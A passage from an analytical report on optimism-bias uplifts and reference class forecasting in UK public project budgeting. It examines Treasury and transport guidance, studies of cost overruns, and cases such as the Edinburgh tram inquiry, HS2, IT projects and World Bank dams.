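The example leaves out the probability of the risk. If the risk had an even chance of occurring, it would cost £15 million on average, and an uplift based on average past overruns would include about that much for it. Deducting the full £30 million removes twice that amount, leaving £36 million of the adjustment when £51 million should remain. A team could remove most of its uplift by preventing a few expensive risks that were unlikely to happen. The 2026 rules set no minimum uplift, though the lower bounds in the older table suggest one.

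The definition of contingency may have the opposite fault, counting some risks twice. Contingency is the remaining uplift plus the value of any identified risk that officials have not prevented, but past overruns already include the cost of risks that nobody prevented. If the Spruce team identified a second risk worth £12 million and did nothing about it, the contingency would rise to £48 million, even though the original uplift presumably already allowed for such risks.

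### The value-for-money case and the budget

Cost estimates matter most in two of the five parts of a UK business case. The economic case covers value for money, counting costs and benefits to society with inflation removed and less weight given to later years. The financial case covers the budget, in the cash the government will have to pay. An uplift can affect whether a project looks worth building, how much money the government sets aside, or both.

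In the Spruce example, HM Treasury puts the £110 million investment cost in the economic case and the £36 million contingency in the financial case. But the Green Book also tells officials to adjust for optimism bias before they calculate the ratio of benefits to costs. Suppose Spruce's benefits are worth £160 million. The ratio would be 1.45 using the £110 million cost and 1.10 using the full £146 million. Officials who copied the example literally would leave the remaining uplift out of the ratio it is meant to correct.

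The transport ministry separates appraisal from budgeting more clearly. Its uplifts apply only to the economic case, where they test whether a scheme would still be worthwhile if past overruns recurred. The budget comes from the project's own risk assessment. The ministry suggests, for example, that a project might hold contingency up to the average of its simulated costs, while the organisation responsible for the wider portfolio holds enough to reach P80. So a rail scheme may have to be worthwhile at 30 percent above its base estimate and then receive a budget that depends on its team's view of the risks. The uplift can help stop a poor scheme, but it provides no money for an overrun that the risk assessment missed.

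### The transport rules in practice

Every transport project with a base cost above £5 million in 2010 prices needs a quantitative risk assessment. Planners also add the standard uplift to the base estimate. They compare this total with the one from the risk assessment and report one of them in the economic case.

Department for Transport guidance gives the example of a local road with a base cost of £24.60 million at the outline stage. The team's risk assessment adds £4.50 million, for a total of £29.10 million. Applying the standard 23 percent uplift to the base cost instead gives £30.25 million. The road has no unusual risks, so the planners attribute the difference to "unknown unknowns" and use the higher figure. They then add 4.3 percent because past forecasts of construction inflation were also too low, which brings the estimate to £31.55 million.

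The ministry expects the uplifted figure to be higher than the one from the risk assessment, and planners to report the uplifted figure in most cases. If the risk assessment gives the higher figure, the project may be riskier than is typical for its class, and planners can use a larger uplift from further up the curve.

Promoters can also argue for a lower uplift with evidence such as an extensive database of similar schemes, an allowance for risks that nobody can list, or independent checks on the estimate. The ministry makes the final decision. It says it doesn't normally expect an uplift below the figure for the next stage, but it contradicts this in its own example, where it says a road at the strategic stage should not go below 46 percent. That is the figure for the strategic stage, and the figure for the next stage is 23 percent.

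In the economic case, the curve can also show ministers the risk that a project will fall to a lower value-for-money category. For example, a road with a base cost of £95 million and benefits of £200 million would cost £117 million with the 23 percent uplift, giving a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.7. If costs overran by 40 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.5, the edge of a lower category. On the curve for roads, about 26 percent of projects overran by at least that much.

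The UK corrects benefit forecasts less strictly than cost forecasts. In the 2020 data, new railways attracted 25 percent fewer passengers than forecast on average, and roads carried 5 percent less traffic. The Green Book calls for lower benefit estimates, but the transport guidance has no standard reduction and asks planners to test lower demand separately. For a railway with £200 million of forecast benefits and a base cost of £100 million, the cost uplift lowers the benefit-cost ratio from 2.0 to 1.54. Cutting the benefits by 25 percent as well would lower it to 1.15. Operating costs have no standard uplift either, because the ministry considers the evidence too uncertain.

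These transport rules come from the May 2024 edition, which the ministry's web page for *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* now describes as the previous version. However, the changes the ministry announced after the new Green Book, in *Forthcoming change* (2026), include none to optimism bias. In the *Transport Appraisal Review* (May 2026), an independent panel that the ministry had asked to examine its methods praised the treatment of benefits but found that project costs receive "relatively little attention". The panel called for more rigorous challenge of cost estimates and more evaluation of finished projects.

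### Homes England's own reference class

The Green Book's preference for an organisation's own evidence has led some public bodies to build narrower reference classes. In 2022 Homes England commissioned Oxford Global Projects to apply reference class forecasting to the housing and regeneration schemes it supports. Staff enter a scheme's standard cost schedule into a workbook, which produces a curve for that mix of works. Two schemes with the same total cost can therefore get different uplifts if their works differ, which a single figure for all buildings would not allow.

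Bartlett and colleagues say that this curve can replace the generic uplift in the economic case if the agency can show that its forecasts are accurate. Staff use the mean for the central estimate and a higher point on the curve to test whether the scheme would survive a bad outcome. The agency plans to update the analysis with data from its own projects. That should gradually make the reference class more relevant, but it also gives the agency more influence over the evidence used to set its uplifts.

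Homes England also uses the curve for budgets, unlike the transport ministry. Staff compare it with the project's risk assessment and with expert advice. If the methods give different contingency figures for a scheme, the agency can use the difference to decide how much to hold centrally.

Sometimes the budget is fixed before anyone has estimated the risk. Staff can then start with the contingency the budget allows and use the curve to find the chance that it will be enough. In the ministry's data for buildings at full business case, for example, a contingency of 13 percent was enough for only half of the projects.

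## Did overruns fall after the UK made uplifts compulsory?

Large British transport projects approved after 2003 came in close to their budgets on average. It is much less clear that the uplifts were the reason, because the earlier overruns used for comparison come from different kinds of project and were probably measured against estimates made at an earlier stage.

### Park's two comparisons

The main direct test is Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021), which covers 39 UK transport projects that each cost more than $100 million, won approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. Adjusted for inflation, they cost on average 5 percent more than budgeted.

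The government no longer held records of projects from before 2003, so Park used the 38 percent average overrun from Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) as the "before" figure. That study of 50 public projects was the basis for the Treasury's table of uplifts.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 from the United States, which had not adopted uplifts. The American projects were of similar size and date, and their teams set budgets by simulating each project's risks. British ministers approved budgets at P50, while American budgets were meant to be P70. Yet 62 percent of the British projects stayed within budget, compared with 53 percent of the American ones.

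| Group | Projects | Average overrun | Median overrun | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, actual budgets | 39 | 5.3% | −4.8% | −58% to 176% |
| UK, budgets raised to P70 | 39 | −4.7% | −13.8% | −63% to 150% |
| US, actual budgets | 68 | 7.7% | 0.0% | −33% to 127% |

Park concluded that reference class forecasting had delivered its promised success.

### What the 38 percent measured

The size of an overrun depends heavily on the estimate it is measured against. Suppose planners first estimate that a road will cost £100 million. By the time the government approves construction, the design is finished and the budget, which now includes contingency, has risen to £120 million. If the road then costs £126 million, it has overrun the early estimate by 26 percent and the approved budget by 5 percent.

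Park used the later kind of estimate, the budget at construction approval, when the design is complete and contingency is included. Park acknowledges that much of the increase in a project's cost happens before then. The earlier review probably measured its 38 percent from an earlier estimate. The Treasury's uplifts for civil engineering fall from 44 and 66 percent to 3 and 6 percent by contract award, which would make little sense if projects still overran by 38 percent from that point. Park's 5 percent is between 3 and 6 percent, so it may show no improvement. However, the 3 and 6 percent were uplifts for projects that had managed their risks well, not averages for all projects.

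The projects also differ in type. Mott MacDonald's set included buildings and equipment, while 35 of Park's 39 are roads, which overran less than railways or buildings in the ministry's 2020 data. Under conventional contracts, the average overrun fell from 47 percent before 2003 to 4 percent afterwards, but for privately financed projects it rose from 1 percent to 9 percent. With only eleven privately financed projects in the first group and eight in the second, that rise is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that overruns fell under every type of contract.

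Park's sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst, and those still under construction in 2019. Late projects often go over budget, so the 5 percent figure probably understates overruns.

Even for these 39 projects, the average overrun is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −8 to 18 percent. One project overran by 176 percent, and the average for the other 38 is below 1 percent. That project should be counted, but an average that depends so much on one project is a weak measure of a national policy. The average is still well below 38 percent, so the gap is more likely due to the difference in starting points than to chance.

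If officials used the uplifts only in the value-for-money case, as the transport ministry's guidance says, the uplifts did not directly enlarge the budgets that Park measured against. They could still have reduced overruns by exposing weak risk assessments or by stopping poor schemes, but Park's data cannot be used to test either explanation.

### How strong is the American comparison?

The American projects averaged an overrun of only 7.7 percent without compulsory uplifts, which suggests that low overruns are normal when researchers measure from a late budget that includes contingency. The American budgets were meant to be more generous, which explains part of the result. Park's figures imply that moving the British road budgets from P50 to P70 raised them by about 10 percent. Cutting the American budgets by the same proportion would make the American overrun about 19 percent, half of the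 supposed British starting point.

On actual budgets, the gap between the countries is 2.4 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The gap grows to 12.4 points in Britain's favour after Park raises the UK budgets to P70. The adjustment is reasonable, since the two countries accepted different levels of risk, but it compares real American budgets with hypothetical British ones. It also assumes that British teams would not have spent any of the extra money.

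Park reports a p-value of 0.032 for the adjusted gap and 0.085 for roads alone. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the first figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the UK's favour, and the second from a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction. Two-sided tests give about 0.065 for all projects and 0.085 for roads, while one-sided tests give about 0.032 and 0.043. The evidence is therefore only a little weaker for roads alone, but it was already borderline for all projects.

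The shares of projects that finished within budget are more informative. If the American budgets had really been P70, a share as low as 53 percent would have been very unlikely (Park's p-value is 0.002). The teams' simulations evidently missed some of the risk, as one would expect from an inside view. The British share of 62 percent is less remarkable, because 39 projects with a true rate of 50 percent would do at least that well about one time in ten.

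Park also credits the method with more stable forecasts, but the British results varied more, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points compared with 27 for the American projects. The 176 percent overrun accounts for most of the difference, and a uniform uplift could not have prevented it.

### The evidence from 2,050 rail projects

*Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, used a much larger sample. Published by the Department for Transport in 2017, it covered 2,050 projects by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, using cost records from 2009 onwards. Most were small jobs, such as track renewals and station improvements, and the median final cost was £509,000.

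Network Rail's forecasts already included an allowance for risk. Its guidelines called for a fixed percentage at the two earliest stages and the average result of a quantitative risk assessment after that. The final column of the table gives the average overrun beyond that allowance.

| Stage | Allowance already in the forecast | Records | Further overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output definition | 60% | 544 | 3% |
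| Feasibility | 40% | 51 | 17% |
| Option selection | Risk assessment | 264 | 18% |
| Single option development | Risk assessment | 783 | 9% |
| Detailed design | Risk assessment | 818 | 4% |

The average across all stages was 7 percent, so the adjusted forecasts were fairly accurate, but the base estimates beneath them were still far too low. The first two rows and the allowances together imply that early base estimates needed an uplift of about 64 percent, close to the 66 percent from the 2002 review that the ministry was already using for the earliest stage. The allowances corrected for optimism, but there is no sign that they had made estimators less optimistic.

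The 64 percent depends on De Reyck and colleagues' assumption that staff had followed the guidelines on average, because Network Rail had not recorded the allowances separately. The researchers also found many errors in the records and removed projects that overran by more than 500 percent or finished more than 50 percent under.

Final costs also cast doubt on the accuracy of the early forecasts. Among projects with a first-stage forecast, 52 percent finished below it, 22 percent above it and 26 percent exactly on it. Costs rarely match a forecast to the pound by accident. The researchers suspected that some teams had spent the whole allowance because it was available, though teams may also have cut work to fit the budget. Either way, part of the forecasts' accuracy came from people adjusting projects to match them. The researchers therefore advised against adding uplifts to individual project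 budgets. They preferred to use uplifts to test the business case and to hold any reserve centrally.

They also recommended that risk assessment should eventually replace uplifts at the later stages, when teams know enough to list the risks. Until then, they kept uplifts of 18, 9 and 4 percent on top of the later risk assessments, because teams were setting their ranges of possible costs too narrowly.

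The same data give mixed support for treating projects individually. Projects that Network Rail ran alone matched their forecasts on average, while those run by a consortium overran by 12 percent, so separate uplifts for the two would be more accurate. But a statistical model using all the recorded features, including size, complexity and type of asset, explained only 8 percent of the variation in overruns. By Kahneman and Tversky's formula, knowing those features would narrow the range of likely outcomes by about 4 percent. An engineer who has inspected the site may know more than the records show.

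In a note accompanying the study, the Department for Transport accepted the new uplifts for its guidance. It warned that an optimism bias of 20 percent did not mean the government had underforecast costs by 20 percent, because the measure ignores contingency. The study left out large improvement schemes from the 2014–19 programme, which had not yet finished. The department said planners of such schemes should contact it and use better evidence where available. The evidence is therefore stronger for routine work than for large schemes, where an overrun costs the most.

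### The check that reviewers asked for

The ministry could settle the question by listing every scheme approved since 2004 with its base estimate, uplifted forecast and final cost, and counting how many exceeded their P50 and P80. De Reyck and colleagues suggested statistically comparing forecasts and outturns since 2004 in their 2021 peer review of the ministry's new uplifts. The consultancy had claimed that 20 to 30 past projects were enough for a sound reference class, and the reviewers wanted better support for that claim. They also understood that the consultancy had studied overruns over time, and asked it to report any trend.

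The National Audit Office has used its past cases to argue that over-optimism persists in public projects. But it chose those cases to illustrate the problem, so they cannot show whether the average overrun has fallen.

According to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries told the government's infrastructure advisers that such large uplifts could distort comparisons between projects. If an uplift leads ministers to reject a good scheme, even a full list of outturns would not show the loss, because the scheme was never built.

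### The dispute over size and cause

Researchers also disagree about how large overruns are. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues studied 258 transport projects worldwide and blamed low estimates on optimism and deliberate deception. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, rejected the study's methods and conclusions and called the choice between error and deception a false dichotomy. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, defended the work and listed 14 statistical errors in the critique.

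Much of the disagreement about the size of overruns is about which budget to measure from. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the formal decision to build, and reports that 86 percent of projects overran, by 28 percent on average. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contract award because they think the earlier one inflates overruns. For the £126 million road, one group could correctly report an overrun of 26 percent and the other 5 percent.

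Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the right baseline for measuring overruns depends on the question. The contract budget suits a study of how well contractors deliver, while the decision budget shows whether ministers had accurate information when they committed the money. Uplifts exist to inform decisions, so the decision budget is a good baseline for judging them. The difference between a 28 percent overrun measured from the decision to build and Park's 5 percent is therefore not evidence of progress.

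Measuring from a later starting point doesn't always make overruns rare. In an earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects, Love himself found that 95 percent ran over, measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that 34 percent of projects in a consultancy's database ran over, but only after removing 56 of the most extreme projects. In a smaller set it collected itself, 65 percent ran over.

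The two sides also disagree about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui emphasise changes of scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that scope changes and bad ground raise costs, but they see planners' bias as the root cause, because planners know such things happen and still allow too little for them.

Their main statistical argument is that honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low. With 86 percent of projects over budget, chance alone cannot explain the overruns. But this does not show that planners were biased, since even an honest estimate of the most likely cost is usually too low.

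Selection can have a similar effect, even when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose ten schemes will each cost £100 million, and unbiased estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of £20 million. If ministers approve the three that look cheapest, their estimates will average about £79 million, and the schemes will overrun by roughly 27 percent.

Interviews provide direct evidence of deception. One American planner told the researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger forecasts so that a local politician could win a federal grant. When the real figures came out, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg's group later heard similar accounts from others. The interviews show that some planners deceive, but not how much of the average overrun comes from deception.

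The dispute was still unsettled in 2019. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) wrote in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy was an artefact of the methods used. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that their critics had quietly corrected one of the 14 errors and ignored the other 13.

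### What an uplift can correct either way

Whichever side is right, an uplift still works as long as the average gap between estimates and outturns stays stable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the bias was constant throughout the 86 years their data cover, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on past projects. The uplift also has to match the stage of the estimate. In the road example, 26 percent is right for the £100 million estimate, but adding it to the £120 million budget would give a forecast of £151 million for a road that costs £126 million.

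The cause of the gap affects what else a government should do. If scope changes explain it, the uplift may predict the final bill correctly, but part of that bill pays for things the original plan left out. Those additions may also bring larger benefits, which a fair appraisal would have to include. If selection explains the gap, the uplift is accurate only while ministers keep choosing schemes in the same way.

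Deception is the hardest case for reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method had little potential where political pressure was the main problem. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should help there too if an independent body makes the check, because it relies on past results instead of the promoter's figures. Park read the British results as support for Kahneman, but they cannot settle the question because nobody knows how much deception there was before or after 2003. Even with an independent check, the promoter can lower the base estimate.

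## Where did uplifts fail, and why?

An uplift protects a project only if it reaches the budget or changes a decision, and on the first Edinburgh tram line it did neither. The promoters cut the allowance in stages and then dropped it, and the line cost far more than they had planned. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Hardie reported in 2023, so many of the emails and spreadsheets behind the estimate are now public.

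### The first Edinburgh tram line

The City of Edinburgh Council planned a tram line from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven on the coast, and gave the job to a company called tie. In December 2007 tie's final business case had a base estimate of £449 million. With tie's own risk allowance the total was £498 million, and the Scottish Government and the council had together committed £545 million.

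Trams started running in 2014, but only as far as York Place in the city centre. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million. *Consequences*, a chapter of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's 2023 report, adds unsettled claims and items that the council or Scottish ministers had paid for from other budgets, such as street repairs and the deficit in tie's pension fund. The inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts the whole line, including a later extension to Newhaven, at more than £1,043 million. Subtracting the extension's £207 million budget leaves about £836 million for the line to York Place.

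| First Edinburgh line | £ million |
|---|---|
| Base estimate, December 2007 | 449 |
| With tie's own risk allowance | 498 |
| Funding committed | 545 |
| Base estimate plus the 2004 P50 uplift for rail (40%) | 629 |
| Base estimate plus the 2004 P80 uplift for rail (57%) | 705 |
| Reported cost of the shortened line | 777 |
| Implied cost including other budgets | about 836 |

The two uplifted figures apply the transport ministry's 2004 rail curve to tie's base estimate. The committed funding was only 21 percent above that estimate, although half of the past rail projects had overrun by about 40 percent or more. The comparison is rough because the curve leaves out general inflation.

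The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, by Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier, puts the overrun at 52 percent after inflation. That is just below the P80 uplift of 57 percent, so a P80 budget might have covered the cost, though only of a shorter line than the council had approved. In 2006 Flyvbjerg described the first practical reference class forecast, which was also for an Edinburgh tram. It covered an earlier plan, Line 2, so its figures can't test the line that opened.

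### How the allowance disappeared

In its 2005 business case, tie classed the tram as standard civil engineering. The Treasury based that category on only three projects, all of them roads, and its starting uplift was 44 percent. Light rail belonged in the non-standard category, which started at 66 percent. The available funding was then 54 percent above the base estimate, enough to cover the 44 percent uplift but not the 66 percent uplift or the ministry's 57 percent P80 uplift for rail.

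The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* reports that a risk manager at tie told the inquiry the higher figure "would just compromise the deliverability of the system" or alarm funders. He also said that Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, had discussed the classification with him, but the official he named denied any part in it.

The company then cut the uplift from 44 percent to 24 percent because staff had made progress in managing 237 identified risks. The person responsible for each risk judged their own progress. The consultancy Arup had already warned that this method probably made the uplift too low.

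By 2007 tie had dropped the uplift. It argued that its risk allowance also covered optimism because it was set at P90, a stricter standard than the usual P80. But if a team underestimates its risks, a simulated P90 is too low. The company's P90 allowance was 15 percent of construction costs, compared with 68 percent on the ministry's rail curve.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier also checked tie's claim that P90 gave a bigger allowance than the official rule. At that late stage, the rule was to add the average result of the risk assessment to the base estimate, then add 6 percent of the total. For the line and a planned branch together, the base estimate was £528.4 million and the average risk £38.6 million, or £567 million in total. Six percent of that is £34 million, so the rule required an allowance of £72.6 million, compared with £51.6 million under P90.

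Following the rule would therefore have added only £21 million, so the rule was also at fault. The 6 percent was the lower bound in the Treasury's table, a target for well-managed projects. The transport ministry's 2006 manual applied it to any light rail scheme at an advanced stage of design, whether or not its managers had met the target.

Outside reviewers didn't correct the estimate. The Office of Government Commerce, which reviewed major public projects, called tie's monitoring of risk "impressive". Transport Scotland thought the 12 percent allowance in an earlier draft was too low, but tie replied that the figure came from its risk assessment. That assessment wrongly assumed that designers would finish their work before tie signed the main construction contract, and that contractors would move the pipes and cables before track-laying began. Moving the pipes and cables alone overran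 by about £50 million, against a risk allowance of less than £11.5 million.

Flyvbjerg helped write the 2004 guidance that tie ignored, so he was not a neutral witness, but his calculations use tie's own figures. The inquiry accepted his main criticisms and recommended that governments review their guidance at least every five years. It said that a council aware of the risk could have renegotiated the contract, paid more for a different split of risk or built a smaller scheme, but it did not claim that a better allowance would have prevented the overrun.

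### The extension to Newhaven

In 2019 the council approved the missing section from York Place to Newhaven after commissioning a reference class forecast. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* began with 152 light rail projects from around the world. Tests showed that new lines had overrun more than extensions, so the consultancy excluded the new lines and kept 89 projects.

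| Newhaven extension | Uplift | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | – | 164.1 |
| P50 | 17% | 192.0 |
| Approved budget | 26% | 207.3 |
| Average of past projects | 32% | 216.6 |
| P80 | 57% | 257.6 |
| P95 | 104% | 334.8 |

The approved budget included an allowance of £31.9 million from the team's risk assessment and £11.3 million from the same 6 percent rule that had added too little for the first line. This time councillors could see that, based on similar past projects, there was a 39 percent chance of going over budget. Raising the budget to P80, the level with an 80 percent chance of being enough, would have cost another £50 million, nearly a third of the base estimate.

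The consultancy advised managers to reduce the chance of a very large overrun by simplifying the project, setting up early warnings and strengthening the delivery team, rather than just adding contingency. It also said this extension might be safer than average because the route was fixed, the design was well advanced and contractors had already moved some of the pipes and cables during the first project.

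The consultancy said it couldn't quantify the effect of those precautions, but suggested they might justify more confidence than the forecast gave. Flyvbjerg supervised this work, though he had told the inquiry that only hard data, never judgement, should move a project away from its reference class. His own firm found this rule hard to follow with a real client. Its advice was reasonable, but it reintroduced the inside view.

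The extension opened in June 2023, within about a month of the forecast's P50 date, despite the pandemic. Its final cost was less certain, as the City of Edinburgh Council was still settling the main construction contract in April 2024 (*Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery*, 2024).

The extension probably did better than the first line, but the forecast was not the only reason. Drawing on expensive lessons from the first line, the council also ran the project directly, kept to its procurement plan and had contractors clear the pipes and cables immediately before building each stretch of track.

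### Who chooses the past projects?

Using documents available in 2005, an analyst could have defended three corrected costs for a tram estimated at £100 million: £144 million by treating it as a road, £157 million by using the P80 for rail, or £166 million by using the Treasury's non-standard category. Someone applying an uplift has to choose which past projects to compare with, which stage of estimate to use and what level of risk to accept.

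Denmark made reference class forecasting compulsory for transport projects soon after the UK did, according to Cantarelli and colleagues. Its transport ministry also introduced fixed reserves. In the late 2000s, a project at the final approval stage carried a reserve of 30 percent on top of its base estimate. The agency building the project controlled 10 percentage points of this, and the ministry held the other 20 centrally until the agency asked for them. The total reserve was therefore a class-wide percentage, but the agency had to justify using most of it.

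Denmark's rail agency, Rail Net Denmark, used reference class forecasting to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner for replacing every signalling system on its network. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) followed the programme over several years. The programme went to plan at first but failed to meet its objectives. In November 2015 the agency announced that the work was proving harder than expected.

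Themsen argues that a network of people and things, such as consultants, databases and forecasting models, produces a cost estimate, and that everyone in the network tries to steer the result. On this view, reference class forecasting doesn't remove bias, because biased people help produce that forecast too. This fits the Edinburgh case, where tie chose a class of road projects whose uplift happened to fit the budget.

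The Danish programme is weaker evidence against the method's accuracy. It is one project, and some projects will exceed even a well-calibrated P80. A programme can also miss its objectives because the technology is difficult, even if its budget was a fair forecast. Themsen's study is more useful for explaining how the people involved shape a forecast than for measuring how often such forecasts are wrong.

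Defenders would restrict the choices. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using statistical tests to decide which projects belong in a class. They found light rail statistically similar to other rail, so a class of light rail alone would discard useful data. The Newhaven forecast used such tests but still left some room for judgement. The difference in cost overruns between new lines and extensions had a p-value of 0.05, right at the usual threshold, and leaving out the new lines lowered the uplift. An independent body can decide which projects to include more safely than the project's sponsor can.

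### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a new railway from London to the West Midlands, and the government originally planned to extend it to Manchester and Leeds. In 2013 ministers set a construction budget of £42.6 billion in 2011 prices. This included £14.4 billion of contingency, about 51 percent of the base estimate, which was generous by the standards of the time.

Even the Treasury's highest uplift for civil engineering, 66 percent, would have been too small. According to an LSE blog post drawing on a 2020 National Audit Office report, the estimate for the main civil engineering work rose 85 percent, from £5,751 million initially to £10,667 million by 2020, with most of the construction still to come. The 66 percent uplift would have raised the initial estimate to only £9,547 million.

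In 2023 the government cancelled HS2 north of the West Midlands. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported an estimate of £49 billion to £57 billion, in 2019 prices, for roughly the section that remained. The 2013 budget for that section was £21.4 billion in 2011 prices, including contingency. Inflation between 2011 and 2019 explains only a small part of the difference.

One explanation is that HS2 didn't fit any class in the Treasury's table, which included no high-speed railway on that scale. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the record. But he replies that most projects are new only to the people running them and use technology that others have used before. HS2's planners, for instance, could have looked at the high-speed lines that several other countries had already built.

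But rail projects have overrun by 85 percent or more before. On the 2004 curve, about one rail project in twenty overran by 80 percent or more. In the larger 2020 dataset, a fifth of rail projects overran their strategic-stage estimates by at least 121 percent. An HS2 planner using those later figures would have considered an 85 percent overrun unpleasant but fairly ordinary. The Treasury's table was probably at least as much to blame as the project's unusual nature.

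The Newhaven forecast reassured Edinburgh councillors that HS2 had been funded at a similar level of risk, with a 33 percent chance of overrun. HS2 proved a poor precedent because it went on to overrun heavily. That one overrun doesn't prove the true chance was higher than 33 percent, but its size shows that a funder can learn little about the possible loss from the chance of an overrun alone.

### A few disasters in IT

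The same problem is more extreme in IT projects. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* reports a median overrun of zero for them, but a mean of 42 percent and a P80 of 50 percent.

These three numbers imply a minimum average overrun for the worst 20 percent of projects. Among 100 projects with equal estimates, the best 50 add nothing to the average overrun or pull it down. The next 30 overran by at most 50 percent each, so together they add at most 1,500 percentage points. An average of 42 percent requires 4,200 points in total, so the worst 20 projects must account for at least 2,700, an average overrun of at least 135 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the 42 percent excludes the most extreme projects.

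A uniform 42 percent uplift would therefore suit almost none of them. If every project were estimated at £10 million, each would get £14.2 million. At least half would need no more than £10 million, while the worst fifth would need £23.5 million or more on average. The total would be about right for a government with hundreds of IT projects, but a small agency with only one would have too much money or far too little.

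A P80 budget doesn't solve this. It would give each project £15 million, and the one in five that exceeded it would go over by an average of at least £8.5 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry also noted that a confidence level gives the chance of exceeding the budget but not how far the cost might exceed it. It suggested that Scottish ministers and councils examine whether some large local projects should be part of the ministers' larger portfolio, which can absorb a loss that would badly hurt one council.

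The early British guidance could not show this risk, because Flyvbjerg (2004) and Cowi had no probability distribution for IT projects.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that managers should reduce the risk of extreme overruns instead of budgeting for them. In their data on 63 light rail projects, the outliers overran by at least 143 percent. They say these projects usually suffer several ordinary problems at once, not a single freak event like a terrorist attack. Managers can therefore break a large project into smaller ones, remove complexity and watch for early signs of trouble. This seems sensible for IT, where a government can often introduce a system in parts. However, they base this argument on the causes of past disasters and do not measure how many disasters such steps prevent.

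### Good dams that an uplift would reject

An uplift can also do harm by stopping projects that should go ahead, as in the study by Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan of 57 World Bank dams dating from 1975 to 2015. Cantarelli and colleagues report that reference class forecasting screened out some loss-making dams but didn't improve the portfolio's overall economic performance.

Dams are especially vulnerable to this because their overruns are large and uneven. The average overrun was 96 percent in another study that Cantarelli and colleagues cite. Suppose five dams each have an estimated cost of $100 million and forecast benefits of $150 million, and they end up costing $100 million, $120 million, $140 million, $160 million and $300 million. The average overrun is 64 percent, so an accurate uplift raises each dam's forecast cost to $164 million, which exceeds its benefits, and the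 government rejects all five.

Three of the five dams would have been worth building. Rejecting all five is still the right decision if the government can't tell which three, because together they cost $820 million and bring $750 million in benefits. The uplift does harm when the appraisal underestimates benefits as well as costs. If the appraisal left out $20 million of benefits from each dam, such as flood control or cheaper power for later industry, the total benefits would be $850 million, and building all five would have been better than building none.

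This matches one conclusion Cantarelli and colleagues draw from the hydropower study, that the more narrowly appraisers define costs and benefits, the more likely they are to miss projects with long-run benefits for society. Correcting the cost forecast makes the whole appraisal more accurate only if the benefit forecast is sound. This objection is weaker for British railways, where appraisals have usually overestimated benefits because passenger forecasts have tended to be too high.

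Uplifts can also discourage funders. Awojobi and Jenkins found that reference class forecasting gave a more reliable cost estimate for the Bujagali dam in Uganda, but warned that asking for so much contingency in advance could scare away lenders. Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for the method, because the road agency's estimates were already fairly accurate. A worldwide uplift would have made good projects there look too expensive.

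One response is to give decision makers a range of outcomes instead of a single corrected cost. Salling and Leleur developed a version that combines data on past overruns with a risk analysis of the project to show the probability that benefits will exceed costs. Ministers can weigh the risk of building a bad project against the risk of rejecting a good one. Cantarelli and colleagues note that no study of this approach shows that it works better than reference class forecasting alone.

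Another response is to let promoters argue for a lower uplift, as the UK does. That could save some of the good dams from rejection, but tie used the same freedom to remove its allowance. A government has to decide whether rejecting good projects or approving bad ones is the worse error. A strict uplift is probably safer for a single very large project that could damage public finances. For a programme of many modest dams in a country short of electricity, rejecting good ones may do more harm than paying for a few bad ones.

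### Cutting the allowance, spending it and planning around it

Edinburgh also provides direct evidence of people manipulating a risk allowance. In February 2008, tie's negotiations with contractors raised the expected cost by a net £18.65 million. A senior manager sent the risk manager a spreadsheet that cut the risk allowance from almost £49 million to £30.3 million, leaving the total unchanged. The risk manager, who had replaced the one involved in the 2005 case, objected that the contractors hadn't taken on the risks.

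In May, just after tie had signed the contracts, its managers wanted a further cut in the risk allowance to pay for last-minute price increases. Changing one risk in the simulation affected the others, so the risk manager replaced its formulas with fixed numbers and reduced the allowance for delays by £1.3 million. He emailed colleagues that he had "pockled" the spreadsheet, a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty, and that the change would help get the result past the council. The company had also moved from P90 to P80 without explaining this to the council, which lowered the allowance for the main line from £31 million to £28 million.

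The inquiry called these sums immaterial next to the whole overrun, but thought the attitude behind them contributed materially to the extra cost. The episode shows that a case-by-case risk assessment offers little protection when the people who need a particular total also control the spreadsheet. A fixed uplift set by somebody else would at least have been harder to alter without the council noticing.

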